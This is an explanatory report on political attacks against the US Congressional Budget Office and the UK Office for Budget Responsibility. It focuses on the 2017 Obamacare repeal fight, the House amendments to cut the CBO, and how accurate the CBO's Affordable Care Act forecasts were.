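# Political attacks on fiscal scorekeepers and how their credibility survives

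## What does a fiscal scorekeeper do, and why is it attacked?

A fiscal scorekeeper is a public office that estimates the cost and other effects of government plans, independently of the politicians who propose them. Its official estimate for a bill or policy is called a score. Two prominent examples are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which has scored bills for the US Congress since 1975, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has made the UK's official economic and fiscal forecasts since 2010. Both regularly publish numbers that governments dislike, and politicians in both countries have responded by trying to discredit, weaken or bypass them.

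### The two offices

Congress created the CBO in 1974 because it wanted an alternative to the executive branch's budget numbers. The office works for congressional committees, chiefly the House and Senate Budget Committees. Congress, whose bills the CBO scores, also chooses its director and sets its budget. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director for a four-year term, after considering the Budget Committees' recommendations and, by law, without regard to party. Press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* suggest that the two committees take turns recommending a candidate. The office has about 270 staff and must ask Congress for funding every year.

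The CBO must produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it publishes about a thousand a year. Its analysts also answer thousands of informal requests while committees are still drafting, often in confidence, so a bill's sponsors may know roughly what the estimate will be and can redraft the bill to get a better one. For changes to the tax code, the CBO has to use estimates from another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation. It makes no policy recommendations because it considers the value judgements they involve to be outside its role.

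In the UK, the Treasury, which is the finance ministry, wrote the official forecasts itself until the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over in 2010. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a paper for the Resolution Foundation think tank, says that in the early years of the country's fiscal rules, outsiders suspected the Treasury of starting from the result it wanted. Three people run the OBR. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, appoints each of them for a five-year term that can be renewed once, according to the OBR's website. The House of Commons Treasury Committee must consent to every appointment and dismissal. George Osborne, the Chancellor who founded the office, gave the committee that veto to put the OBR's independence beyond doubt, according to the committee's report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

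The OBR is more vulnerable on funding. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts its budget at £6.372 million a year until 2027-28, which comes out of the Treasury's own allocation. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), which sets the UK's fiscal rules and guides the OBR's work, commits the Treasury to fixing that funding at least three years ahead. This gives the OBR some notice of a cut, but the Treasury still decides how much it gets.

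Twice a year the OBR publishes a five-year forecast, the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (EFO). It also checks the government's own costings of tax and welfare measures. The Treasury sends a note estimating what a measure will raise or cost, the OBR questions it, and the two discuss it until the OBR can endorse the figure as "reasonable and central". If they cannot agree, the OBR can say so in public. Its remit is narrower than the CBO's in that it may neither comment on the merits of a policy nor examine an alternative to it, so it cannot cost an opposition party's manifesto. The CBO regularly publishes volumes of options for reducing the deficit.

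### One small bill in numbers

Suppose a federal programme pays 3 million people $1,000 a year each towards health insurance. If the law stays the same, the programme will cost $30 billion over ten years. That estimate is part of the baseline, the CBO's projection of spending, revenue and deficits if current laws generally remain in place. The score of any bill is the estimated change from this baseline.

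A senator now proposes to halve the payment to $500 and to cut a business tax. If everyone stayed in the programme, the government would save $15 billion. But insurance would cost each person $500 more, so the analysts expect 600,000 people to leave. The government would pay nothing for those people, which raises the saving to $18 billion. The tax cut costs $20 billion, so the bill's score is a $2 billion increase in deficits.

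| Step | Effect on deficits over ten years |
|---|---|
| Halve the payment, with nobody leaving | −$15 billion |
| 600,000 people leave the programme | −$3 billion |
| Cut the business tax | +$20 billion |
| Score | +$2 billion |
| Extra revenue from a larger economy | −$3 billion |
| Dynamic score | −$1 billion |

A conventional score like this one allows for changes in behaviour, such as people dropping their insurance, but holds the size of the economy fixed. A dynamic score lets it change too. If the tax cut leads firms to invest more and the economy grows, revenue rises, here by $3 billion. In the CBO's experience, such feedback has generally been small compared with a policy's direct effects. It is small here too, but it is enough that the bill now reduces deficits instead of adding to them.

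Suppose that 200,000 of the 600,000 people who leave the programme get insurance through an employer. The coverage estimate is then that 400,000 more people would be uninsured than under the baseline. Similar estimates, running into many millions, were central to the 2017 fight over US health law. A coverage estimate depends on the same judgement about behaviour as the score does. If only 200,000 people left the programme, fewer would end up uninsured, but the saving would shrink from $18 billion to $16 billion. A sponsor who disputes the coverage estimate by arguing that fewer people would leave therefore has to accept a smaller saving.

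Nobody can observe these departures in advance. The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. CBO (2025) lists six common sources of uncertainty in its estimates, including behavioural responses, vague legislative language and a shortage of data.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of this. Suppose the business tax cut exists and is about to expire. Measured against current law, renewing it costs $20 billion. A current-policy baseline assumes that expiring measures continue, so the renewal appears to cost nothing and the whole bill appears to save $18 billion. Senators fought over this choice in 2025.

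### Why a score has force

In the US, much of a score's power comes from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Most other contested bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. According to PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, Congress first adopts a budget resolution that sets how much named committees must save or raise, typically over ten years. The bill must then meet several restrictions. The best known is the Byrd rule, which bars what the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) calls "extraneous" matter, including provisions that have no effect on the budget and those that would raise deficits beyond the years the resolution covers. Waiving the rule also takes 60 votes.

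Suppose the resolution required the Senate Finance Committee to reduce deficits by at least $1 billion. The same invented bill would miss that target by $3 billion under a conventional score, just meet it under a dynamic score, and exceed it by $17 billion against a current-policy baseline.

The CBO does not enforce any of these limits. Its estimates are advisory, and it stresses that Congress can use them to enforce budget rules but does not have to. By law, the Senate Budget Committee's estimates determine the spending and revenue levels used for the Byrd rule, as the annotated text from Budget Counsel (2018) shows. The CBO's score binds senators because that committee ordinarily adopts it, but a determined majority could use the committee's role to substitute other numbers.

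Under the Charter, the British government adopts the OBR's forecasts as its official ones. Of 35 such offices in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only those of the UK, Belgium and the Netherlands produce the official forecast. The government has also set itself fiscal rules, and the OBR judges whether it is on course to meet them. The main rule is that revenue must cover day-to-day spending by 2029-30, and the margin by which the forecast shows the government meeting it is called headroom.

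Headroom tends to be thin. In March 2025 the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made cuts totalling £14 billion to meet her rules, which left her with £9.9 billion of headroom. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR at the time, told MPs that this made policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in the forecast, City AM's *OBR chair* reported. By comparison, the OBR later put government borrowing for 2025-26 at £138 billion. At the Budget of 28 October 2026 the headroom was £15 billion, after conflict in the Middle East had reduced it by more than £8 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). The OBR aims for a central forecast, meaning the outcome is equally likely to be above or below it, so a government with no headroom would have about a one-in-two chance of breaking its rule.

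A Chancellor may reject the forecast if the government explains its reasons to Parliament, but has reason to be cautious because lenders may then charge more. Drawing on studies of many countries, Curtice and colleagues estimate that effective fiscal rules with an independent monitor cut government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, or £37-55 billion a year for the UK. The sterling figure is rough because it applies an international average to all British public debt and cannot separate the monitor's effect from that of the rules, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the OBR's budget.

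### Why sponsors attack

Politicians can call a plan affordable until someone puts a figure on it. A scorekeeper publishes a figure that opponents and undecided colleagues can quote, often at a bad time for the plan's sponsors. The CBO's estimate of a bill usually comes after committee approval and before the full chamber votes, when sponsors are trying to secure votes. In an archived account of its work, the CBO reported growing demand for estimates of bills that were going to a vote without first passing through committee, which leaves even less time to consider the estimate. In the UK, the OBR releases its Economic and Fiscal Outlook (EFO) as soon as the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech, and Curtice and colleagues observe that the Chancellor cannot control the day's headline.

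Scorekeepers may also be attacked because they are credible. Philip Joyce, a University of Maryland professor who has written a history of the CBO, argued in an article excerpted on the economics blog Econbrowser in June 2025 that every CBO Director has expected sponsors to hit back at an unwelcome estimate, and that the office's credibility forces them to. Sponsors could ignore an estimate that nobody believed. If Joyce is right, a burst of attacks is poor evidence that an office has lost its standing, and silence might be a worse sign.

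Politicians also attack scorekeepers to shift blame. When money is short, a minister can present a tax rise or a spending cut as the forecaster's doing. Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026) reports that MPs on the Treasury Committee told policymakers in September 2026 to stop this. Curtice and colleagues compare blaming the forecaster to blaming referees for the poor state of football. They attribute the shortage of money to low growth and rising demands on the state, and estimate that tax revenue would be about £400 billion higher if the economy had kept growing as fast as it did before the financial crisis.

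The attacks take six main forms:

- Disputing the record: critics point to past estimates that missed and argue that the new one deserves no weight.
- Alleging bias: critics put the number down to the political sympathies of the people who produced it.
- Cutting money or staff: whoever controls the office's budget shrinks it, or threatens to.
- Replacing the head: politicians remove the person in charge, or wait for the term to end and choose someone more congenial.
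- Promoting rival estimates: a ministry, the White House or a friendly think tank produces a more convenient figure, and sponsors cite that one.
- Bypass: sponsors act without a score, or change the rules so that an unwelcome score no longer counts.

Some of these attacks are easier in one country than in the other. A British Chancellor cannot dismiss the OBR's chair without the Treasury Committee's consent, while congressional leaders can choose a new CBO Director every four years. After ministers shut the OBR out of the 2022 "mini-budget", Parliament passed a "fiscal lock" to make the OBR harder to bypass. If the government announces measures that cost or save at least 1% of GDP in any year without an OBR forecast, the OBR must publish its own costing without waiting to be asked, unless the measures are a temporary response to an emergency. The head of a scorekeeper can also leave for reasons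 other than a political attack. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after a website fault let outsiders read the Economic and Fiscal Outlook before the Budget speech.

### Attack and criticism

Scorekeepers make mistakes, and many people who point them out mean no harm. Ordinary critics identify a flawed step in the method, explain the flaw and propose a change that would apply to everyone's bills, while attackers try to get a particular estimate disregarded. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the critic would want the same correction made to an opponent's bill.

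Curtice and colleagues are critics by that test. They want to enlarge the OBR's three-member committee, noting that comparable bodies average six members. They also want the office to publish its forecast before the Budget, without the new measures, to end the leaks and guesswork. Other complaints are about the rules a scorekeeper has to apply. The Future Governance Forum's *Do the UK’s fiscal rules need to change?* objects to economic debate that focuses narrowly on headroom. A House of Lords committee has pointed out that a government can meet the debt rule by promising future action that never comes, according to Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026). The OBR cannot fix that flaw because it must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, however implausible. The CBO likewise has to score a bill as written.

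The form of an objection does not show whether it is criticism or a political attack. A rival estimate with published workings or a careful count of past errors may be excellent criticism. Joyce considers complaints from disappointed sponsors normal. He is alarmed by only two features of the 2025 attacks: critics claimed that CBO staff were politically biased, based on some employees' donations over 25 years, and the Budget Committees did not defend the office as they had in the past.

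A fair criticism of method can later serve a political purpose. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's general paper *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* (2020) argued that the current-law baseline can mislead, since Congress typically extends tax breaks and programmes that are due to expire. The criticism was fair, and it blamed constraints set by Congress rather than the CBO. Five years later, senators trying to pass an expensive tax bill used the same argument.

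## What happened to the Congressional Budget Office in the 2017 health-law fight?

In January 2017 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House together for the first time in ten years. Since 2010 they had promised to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health-insurance law also known as Obamacare. It had brought insurance to millions of people, mainly by expanding Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and subsidising private plans on new marketplaces known as exchanges. With only 52 senators, Republicans could not end debate on an ordinary bill, so they chose reconciliation. That January's budget resolution required two committees in each chamber to reduce deficits by at least $1 billion each. A repeal bill therefore needed a score, which would come with a coverage estimate.

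The CBO's director was Keith Hall, a conservative economist. Congressional Republicans, including Tom Price, had picked him in 2015, and by 2017 Price was President Trump's health secretary.

### Criticism before the score

House leaders published their bill, the American Health Care Act, on 6 March, and two committees approved it three days later without waiting for the CBO's estimate. White House officials were already telling people not to believe the estimate when it came. Sean Spicer, the press secretary, said that anyone looking to the CBO for accuracy was "looking in the wrong place" (Paletta, 2017, *White House attacks on CBO could set up months of brawling*). On 12 March Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director, said on television that Congress sometimes asked the CBO's staff "to do stuff that they're not capable of doing".

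Mulvaney's evidence was the CBO's forecast of Obamacare enrolment, which he said was 8 million too high. Graves and Sharockman (2017), in *Fact-checking Trump White House health care claims*, rated the argument half true. The CBO had expected far more people to buy plans on the exchanges than actually did, but the experts Graves and Sharockman consulted thought it could still score the new bill.

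The CBO had not yet published its analysis, so neither man could have been objecting to a step in it. William Hoagland, a former Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee, said this timing and the signs of coordination bothered him most. In *Attacks on CBO raise fears on Capitol Hill*, Koss and Cahlink (2017) quote him calling it "unbelievably ignorant" of Spicer to suggest that the bill needed no score at all. The White House still had some idea of what was coming. Graves and Sharockman noted that critics of the bill were already saying 6 to 15 million people would lose their insurance.

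### The March estimate and the House vote

On 13 March the CBO estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people uninsured in 2026 than under current law. Part of the saving would come from fewer people having Medicaid or subsidies, so Republicans who wanted to advertise the saving had to explain the coverage loss.

Mulvaney called part of the report "absurd", and Price said he disagreed with it "strenuously". The next morning, as a snowstorm hit Washington, Mulvaney joked on CNN that according to the CBO it was sunny and 75 degrees. Other Republicans were less dismissive, including Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee and said the report concerned him. Hoagland had expected a backlash and emailed Hall on the morning of 13 March, telling him not to take the criticism personally. Hall replied that he was doing the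 job he was paid to do.

Earlier presidents had quarrelled with the office too. In 1994 Democrats were furious when the CBO found that Bill Clinton's health plan would greatly increase deficits. In 2014 the Obama administration objected to an estimate that raising the minimum wage to $10.10 an hour would eliminate about 500,000 jobs, while Trump, then a private citizen, was citing the CBO against Obamacare. But Jason Furman, Obama's former chief economist, told Paletta that he had tried to keep such disputes to the policy and avoid attacking the office's legitimacy. Furman was not neutral about the new administration, but Hoagland, a Republican, also thought the 2017 attacks went beyond the usual complaints.

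The bill got through the House because Republicans amended it, not because the White House discredited the score. On 24 March Speaker Paul Ryan withdrew the bill for lack of votes. Some moderates objected to the coverage losses, while the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, complained that the bill left too much of Obamacare in place. Tom MacArthur, a moderate from New Jersey, then worked out an amendment with Mark Meadows, the caucus's chairman, that would let states waive some of Obamacare's insurance rules. On 4 May the House passed the amended bill by 217 votes to 213, before the CBO had scored it.

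House leaders only partly bypassed the CBO. They could hold a vote without a score, but the bill still had to meet its savings target to keep its protection from a filibuster in the Senate. A shortfall could have forced the House to vote again, so they waited for the CBO's report before sending the bill to the Senate.

The estimate came on 24 May, and the bill comfortably met the target. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1628 American Health Care Act of 2017* (2017) put the saving at $119 billion over ten years, $32 billion less than for a version the House Rules Committee posted in March. The bill would increase the number of uninsured people by 14 million in 2018, 19 million in 2020 and 23 million in 2026, according to HPM Matters' summary, *CBO Report with Cost Estimates for H.R. 1628, American Health Care Act* (2017). That year, 51 million people under 65 would have no insurance,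 compared with 28 million under current law.

The saving had shrunk by almost two-thirds since 13 March, mostly because leaders had given money away to win votes. Leaders knew from the first score how much they could afford to give. So the CBO's work helped the bill's sponsors as well as hurting them, and they relied on its deficit figures while denouncing the coverage estimate from the same model.

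A week later, Mulvaney asked in an interview with the Washington Examiner whether "the day of the CBO" had "come and gone". He also suggested that a senior CBO analyst was biased because she had worked on health policy in the Clinton administration. He had argued in March that the office was not up to the job, but now he was also questioning its motives, even though its director, a Republican appointee, had signed off on the estimate.

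### The Senate bills

Senate leaders wrote their own bill, and the CBO scored several versions of it.

| Date of score | Bill | More people uninsured in 2026 | Effect on deficits over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | House bill as introduced | 24 million | −$337 billion |
| 24 May | House bill as passed | 23 million | −$119 billion |
| 26 June | Senate leaders' bill | 22 million | −$321 billion |
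| 19 July | Repeal with no replacement | 32 million | −$473 billion |
| 20 July | Revised Senate bill, without the Cruz amendment | 22 million | −$420 billion |

Within hours of the June score, Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, said the CBO's analysis showed that the bill would not fix Obamacare's flaws. She said she would vote against even taking it up. The next day the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, postponed the vote.

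On 12 July the White House released a video on Twitter that criticized the CBO's old exchange forecast and accused it of measuring Medicaid cuts against a faulty baseline. Maya MacGuineas, who heads the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, answered both complaints in *White House video continues dispiriting pattern of CBO attacks* (The Hill, 2017). She conceded that the exchange forecast had been far too high, though she thought the CBO had come close on the total number of uninsured people. The CBO had to score the repeal bills against its March 2016 projections because Congress had built its budget on them and passed that budget almost a year late. The complaint about the baseline was reasonable, and MacGuineas agreed that a newer one would have been more accurate. But the White House was blaming the CBO for following an instruction from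 the same Congress that was trying to pass the bill.

The next attack was a rival estimate. Ted Cruz, a conservative senator from Texas, had proposed letting any insurer that sold plans meeting Obamacare's standards also sell cheaper plans that did not. If healthy people moved to the cheaper plans, those left in the standard ones would be sicker on average, and their premiums would rise. The CBO needed more time to estimate this effect and left the amendment out of its 20 July score, as the Coalition on Human Needs (2017), an alliance of anti-poverty groups, pointed out. The revised bill also contained $756 billion in Medicaid cuts, according to the same group.

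That week Price's health department circulated its own analysis, which projected that Cruz's amendment would lower premiums and increase enrolment. Some Republicans had suggested that the Senate could use the administration's figures if the CBO's were not ready. A second opinion on such an uncertain question could have been valuable, but Price was campaigning for the bill, and outside analysts complained that his department had released too little of its method for anyone to check the result.

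On 25 July McConnell put the revised bill, including Cruz's amendment, to the Senate. The CBO had not scored the full package, so supporters could not show that it stayed within the budget's limits, and it needed 60 votes. The health department's analysis did not lower that threshold. The package failed by 43 votes to 57, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2017). It would also have failed if it had needed only a simple majority, because nine Republicans voted against it.

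### The amendments to cut the CBO

While the Senate was voting, some House Republicans attacked the CBO itself. On 24 July Morgan Griffith of Virginia, together with Meadows, Jim Jordan of Ohio and Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, proposed abolishing its Budget Analysis Division. They used the Holman rule, which lets any member propose cutting particular federal jobs or salaries by amending a spending bill, without going through the committee responsible. The rule dates from 1876. The House dropped it in 1983, and Republicans brought it back in January 2017, as Government Executive's *House Lawmakers to CBO Analysts* (2017) explains.

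The division's 89 employees made up about a third of the CBO's staff, and their salaries came to $15 million a year. The spending bill proposed $48.5 million for the whole office. The R Street Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, and Demand Progress, a left-wing campaign group, said in a joint letter of protest that the division produced the spending baseline and the office's formal and informal cost estimates. Griffith's amendment would have moved all these duties to the Director's office without the people who did them.

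Meadows's own version made the same cuts and required the Director to assemble estimates from four think tanks: the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, both on the right, and the Brookings Institution and the Urban Institute, which lean towards the centre-left. Griffith also liked the idea and said the CBO should become "an aggregator of predictions" from groups across the political spectrum. In March, Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker, had proposed abolishing the CBO and having outside scorers supply three to five estimates of every bill, from which lawmakers could pick the best.

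Competing estimates can expose a weak assumption, but the plan had practical problems as a replacement for the CBO. None of the four think tanks produced close to a thousand cost estimates a year, and committees had no obvious way to consult them in confidence about unpublished drafts. A reconciliation bill also has to meet a target in dollars. If two estimates put it above the target and two below, somebody would have to choose between them, and Gingrich wanted the politicians voting on the bill to make that choice.

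A third amendment, from Perry, cut the CBO's funding by about half, from $48.5 million to $23 million, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Dangerous Effort to Undermine the Work of the Congressional Budget Office*.

The sponsors said openly that the CBO's estimates had provoked them. In Roll Call's *House to Vote on CBO Staff Cuts* (2017), Perry said the score of the health bill showed "either their process is flawed or it's completely political". Meadows was also worried about how the CBO would score the coming tax bill, but he said his main complaint was that the office kept building new estimates on assumptions that had already failed. Griffith cited a sale of radio spectrum that the CBO had expected to raise nothing and that brought in $40 billion. Some of these complaints about accuracy had substance, but abolishing the division would not have resolved any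 of them, and the sponsors offered no new method beyond using other people's estimates.

The House Rules Committee let Griffith's and Perry's amendments reach the floor but blocked Meadows's because a spending bill was not the place to dictate how the CBO should analyse legislation. Meadows conceded there was a "high probability" the remaining attempt would fail.

Members voted late on the evening of 26 July. The chair had judged that Perry's cut passed on a voice vote, in which members simply call out, and a recorded vote then reversed the result. The Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2018* (2017) lists every member's vote on both amendments. Perry's lost by 107 to 314 and Griffith's by 116 to 309. No Democrat supported either, and the Republicans split almost evenly:

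| Amendment | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry: cut the CBO's funding by about half | 107 | 124 | 190 |
| Griffith: abolish the Budget Analysis Division | 116 | 120 | 189 |

The wide margins therefore came from the Democrats. Among Republicans, the division survived by four votes. The danger was somewhat smaller than that margin suggests, because members who expect an amendment to fail can safely vote for it in protest. Some may not have known what they were voting on. Rob Bishop of Utah had warned Roll Call that under this procedure hundreds of members would come in, look at the board and ask, "Does anybody know what this does?" When the House reached Perry's amendment, seven Republicans, including Budget Committee chair Diane Black, switched from yes to no, and seven others, including Perry, switched from no to yes.

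Bishop voted for both amendments, although he had fought the return of the Holman rule. MacArthur, whose compromise had got the health bill through the House, voted against both. Jodey Arrington, who chaired the House Budget Committee during the 2025 tax fight, also voted against both. Mike Johnson, who was Speaker during that later fight, opposed Perry's cut but voted to abolish the division.

### Who defended the office

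The strongest defence came from all eight former CBO directors, whom Congresses under both parties had appointed. On 21 July they wrote to congressional leaders to object to attacks on the office's "integrity and professionalism". They pointed out that the CBO consulted researchers with a wide range of views and published its methods and forecasting record, and they asked Congress to keep relying on its estimates, as it had for four decades. The letter could not settle whether the health scores were right, and the former directors were obviously attached to the agency. But it made the charge of partisanship harder to believe, since several of the signatories were Republicans with no reason to protect Obamacare.

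Some serving Republicans opposed the amendments even though they had much more to lose. Kevin Brady, who chaired the House's tax-writing committee and had helped take the repeal bill through it, wrote to colleagues with the committee's senior Democrat, Richard Neal. They urged a vote against the amendments, arguing that Congress could not do its work without the CBO's analysis, according to KFF Health News' *Conservatives, Angry Over CBO’s Health Law Numbers, Fail In Bid*. Republican leaders also opposed the cuts, though they maintained that the CBO's models were faulty, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

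Tom Cole of Oklahoma, another Republican, was blunter, calling Griffith's amendment "petty and arbitrary" and objecting that the employees would lose their jobs without a hearing, for sincere work that some members disliked. His argument did not depend on the CBO having been right. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had made a similar argument in March. He thought it fair to ask why the old coverage forecasts had missed, but he wanted an umpire, even one that was sometimes wrong, because everyone else offering numbers had a motive. He added that Republicans would rightly be upset if Democrats ignored a score.

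Democrats defended the office too, mostly by accusing Republicans of trying to remove a neutral scorekeeper. Democrats' votes mattered more than their speeches, which Republicans could easily discount because the scores were helping Democrats.

### How much the scores mattered

The repeal effort failed in the Senate over three days. Senators rejected the leaders' bill on 25 July and repeal without a replacement, by 45 votes to 55, on the 26th. McConnell then tried a much narrower bill, the "skinny repeal", which mainly removed the penalties for going without insurance. The CBO estimated within hours that 16 million more people would be uninsured under it. The bill failed by 49 votes to 51 early on 28 July. Collins, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and John McCain of Arizona were the only Republicans to vote against it.

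Critics of the CBO partly blamed it for the failure of the Republican effort. In *They can't even cut $15 million*, a furious article for Americans for Limited Government, which supported Griffith's amendment, Hong (2017) argued that the office's projections had devastated the effort at every stage and "helped doom" it. Hong had a reason to exaggerate, because the article argued for punishing the office. But opponents did quote the numbers constantly, and Collins cited the CBO's analysis when she came out against the Senate bill.

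Plenty of evidence points to other causes. The House passed its bill knowing that the CBO had put the coverage loss at 24 million. On 25 July, after all the scores in the table above, 50 Republican senators still voted to begin debate. Hospitals, doctors' groups, patients' groups and several Republican governors opposed the bills, some because they could see the effect on their own budgets. Several of the senators who blocked the leaders' bill were conservatives who thought it repealed too little, and a smaller estimate of coverage losses would not have won them over. Opponents would also have had estimates without the CBO, since others were circulating before 13 March, but Republicans could have dismissed those sources more easily.

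On 26 July, seven Republicans voted against repeal without a replacement. Six of them had voted for much the same thing in December 2015, when President Obama was certain to veto it. They seem to have changed their minds because the bill might now become law. The CBO could still have mattered, because a coverage estimate is much harder for senators to ignore when they may have to answer for the result.

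McCain's vote is the hardest to attribute. In July he complained that the skinny repeal offered no real replacement and that leaders had skipped the usual hearings. In September Cassidy and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had a new bill, which would turn much of Obamacare's funding into grants to the states. Republicans had to pass it by the end of the month, when their reconciliation powers expired. McCain refused to support it, partly because there would be no full CBO score in time and so no reliable answers about its cost or whom it would help or hurt. On 25 September the CBO said in a preliminary assessment that millions fewer people would have insurance, but that it needed several more weeks to estimate how many. Collins announced her opposition that evening, and the leaders dropped the vote the next day. Cassidy, who had defended the CBO in March, had been ready to go ahead without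 the full score.

The scores were probably one of several causes of the bill's defeat. If any of the three Republicans who voted no in July had switched, Vice President Mike Pence could have broken the tie. The CBO therefore had to sway only one senator to affect the outcome, and Collins and McCain both said that its work, or the lack of it, figured in their decisions. It had less influence on the other 49 Republicans, most of whom had accepted the coverage losses or did not believe they would happen.

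### Afterwards

Congress raised the CBO's budget to about $49.9 million for the 2018 fiscal year, up from $46.5 million the year before and more than the House bill had proposed. But the Republicans who had protected the office wanted something in return. Black had defended her vote against Griffith's amendment by promising hearings on the CBO's work, and the House Budget Committee held a series of them in early 2018. Members asked about the CBO's assumptions, its methods and how much of its modelling outsiders could see, which was a better way to pursue Meadows's complaint than firing the analysts.

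Republicans also kept using the CBO's scores. In November 2017 the CBO estimated that ending the penalties for going without insurance would save $338 billion over ten years and leave 13 million more people uninsured by 2027. The saving depended on a forecast that many people would drop their coverage or never sign up without the penalties, the kind of judgement about behaviour that the White House had ridiculed in March. Republicans wrote the change into their tax bill, where the saving allowed larger tax cuts, and the bill became law in December.

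Nobody forced Hall out while he was producing the health estimates. He served out his term, which ended in January 2019, and stayed on until a successor was ready. In June 2019 congressional leaders replaced him with Phillip Swagel, an economist who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury. Hall may have lost some Republican support for a second term because of the estimates, but Democrats, who had defended him in 2017, controlled the House by then and accepted the change.

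## Were the critics right that the forecasts were wrong?

In 2017 the critics' main evidence against the CBO was its forecasting record on the Affordable Care Act, and they were right about the number they quoted most. The conservative Heritage Foundation called the CBO's performance "abysmal" because the CBO had expected 21 million people to enrol through the law's marketplaces in 2016 and only 11.5 million did. Other counts for that year range from about 10 million to 12 million, partly because people drop out during the year, but all are roughly half the forecast.

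The CBO did much better on how many people would have insurance at all. When the law passed in March 2010, the CBO expected 92% of people under 65 to be insured in 2016, and in May 2013 it lowered that forecast to 89%. A federal survey later put the figure at 90%, up from 83% in 2013, according to the CBO's review of its own forecasts.

The legal-news site Mondaq published a comparison of the 2010 forecast with the CBO's March 2016 estimate. The figures are in millions of people under 65. CHIP is a public insurance programme for children.

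| Coverage in 2016 | 2010 forecast without the law | 2010 forecast with the law | March 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 162 | 158 | 155 |
| Medicaid and CHIP | 35 | 51 | 68 |
| Marketplaces | none | 22 | 12 |
| Other | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| Uninsured | 52 | 22 | 27 |

The CBO overestimated marketplace enrollment by 10 million people and underestimated Medicaid and CHIP enrollment by 17 million, but it underestimated the number of uninsured people by only 5 million. The last column adds up to more than the population because some people have two kinds of insurance.

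### Why so few people used the marketplaces

Employers account for part of the gap. The CBO thought some would stop offering insurance once their workers could buy subsidised plans elsewhere, and CBO (2013) expected the law to reduce employer coverage by 6 million people in 2016. CBO (2017) reported that fewer employers had dropped coverage than expected. Workers who keep an employer's plan are still insured, so this mistake inflated the marketplace forecast but had little effect on the forecast of the uninsured. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank that defended the CBO in 2017, points out that the office had warned of this in a 2012 analysis, which showed that marketplace enrolment depended heavily on what employers did, while total coverage and total cost hardly did. But even if all 6 million had been expected to move to the marketplaces, about 4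 million of the shortfall would remain unexplained.

The CBO also underestimated the uninsured rate, partly because some states refused to expand Medicaid. In 2010 it assumed that every state would take part, as the law required. The Supreme Court made expansion optional in 2012, and 19 states still had not expanded Medicaid in 2017. CBPP used an estimate that 4 to 5 million more people would have had insurance if those states had joined. Adjusting for this raises the CBO's 2010 forecast of the uninsured rate from 7.6% to 9.4%, compared with an actual rate of 10.4%. The adjustment is fair, since nobody could expect the CBO to forecast a court ruling. But the ruling does not explain the error in the CBO's marketplace forecast. If anything, it should have increased marketplace enrolment, because some people just above the poverty line in those states could buy subsidised plans instead of joining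 Medicaid.

The Medicaid forecast looks worse given that 19 states had not expanded the program, since enrolment still came in far above expectations. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, made this one of its main complaints, saying the expansion cost $68 billion in 2015 against a forecast of $42 billion. Some critics overstate the miss. The Washington Examiner's *CBO confirms one big, beautiful bill is a $1.2 trillion spending cut* says that 19.5 million people had joined through the expansion by the end of the forecast period in 2019, compared with the 13 million CBO expected. But CBO's *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance Coverage for People Under Age 65* (2019) counts only 12 million such adults in 2018. Still, a forecast of 13 million from all states implies fewer than 12 million from about two-thirds of them.

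The Medicaid and marketplace errors partly cancelled out in the budget because they went in opposite directions. The CBO's 2010 estimate of what the government would spend on the two in 2014 and 2015 was 14% too high, and its 2013 estimate was 14% too low. For 2016, the 2010 estimate was 43% too high and the 2013 estimate 29% too high. The government's Medicare and Medicaid actuaries, the RAND Corporation and the Lewin Group, a consultancy, also made forecasts in 2010. The CBO's was much closer than theirs for the first two years and about as wrong as their average for 2016. These comparisons come from the CBO, but they make it hard to argue that it favoured Obama's law, because it overestimated how much the law's insurance subsidies would cost.

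A stronger complaint is that the CBO was slow to revise its forecasts. In March 2015 it still forecast 21 million marketplace enrollees for 2016, according to KFF's *Assessing ACA Marketplace Enrollment*, although only 10.2 million people had paid-up plans that month. The CBO expected growth partly because it thought some employers would drop coverage, but enrolment would have had to double in a year. It later cut the forecast to 13 million.

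### The test of the individual mandate

The third explanation for low enrollment in the marketplaces is the individual mandate, the rule that most people had to have insurance or pay a penalty. The CBO believed the mandate was bringing in millions of people who would otherwise go without insurance, and its 2017 scores reflected that belief. It first estimated that the House bill would leave 14 million more people uninsured in the opening year, before any of the bill's spending cuts took effect, mostly because the penalties would end. The Washington Examiner's *Government report reveals CBO was scandalously off in Obamacare estimates* points out that the CBO expected 5 million people to leave Medicaid mainly for the same reason, even though Medicaid was free to them.

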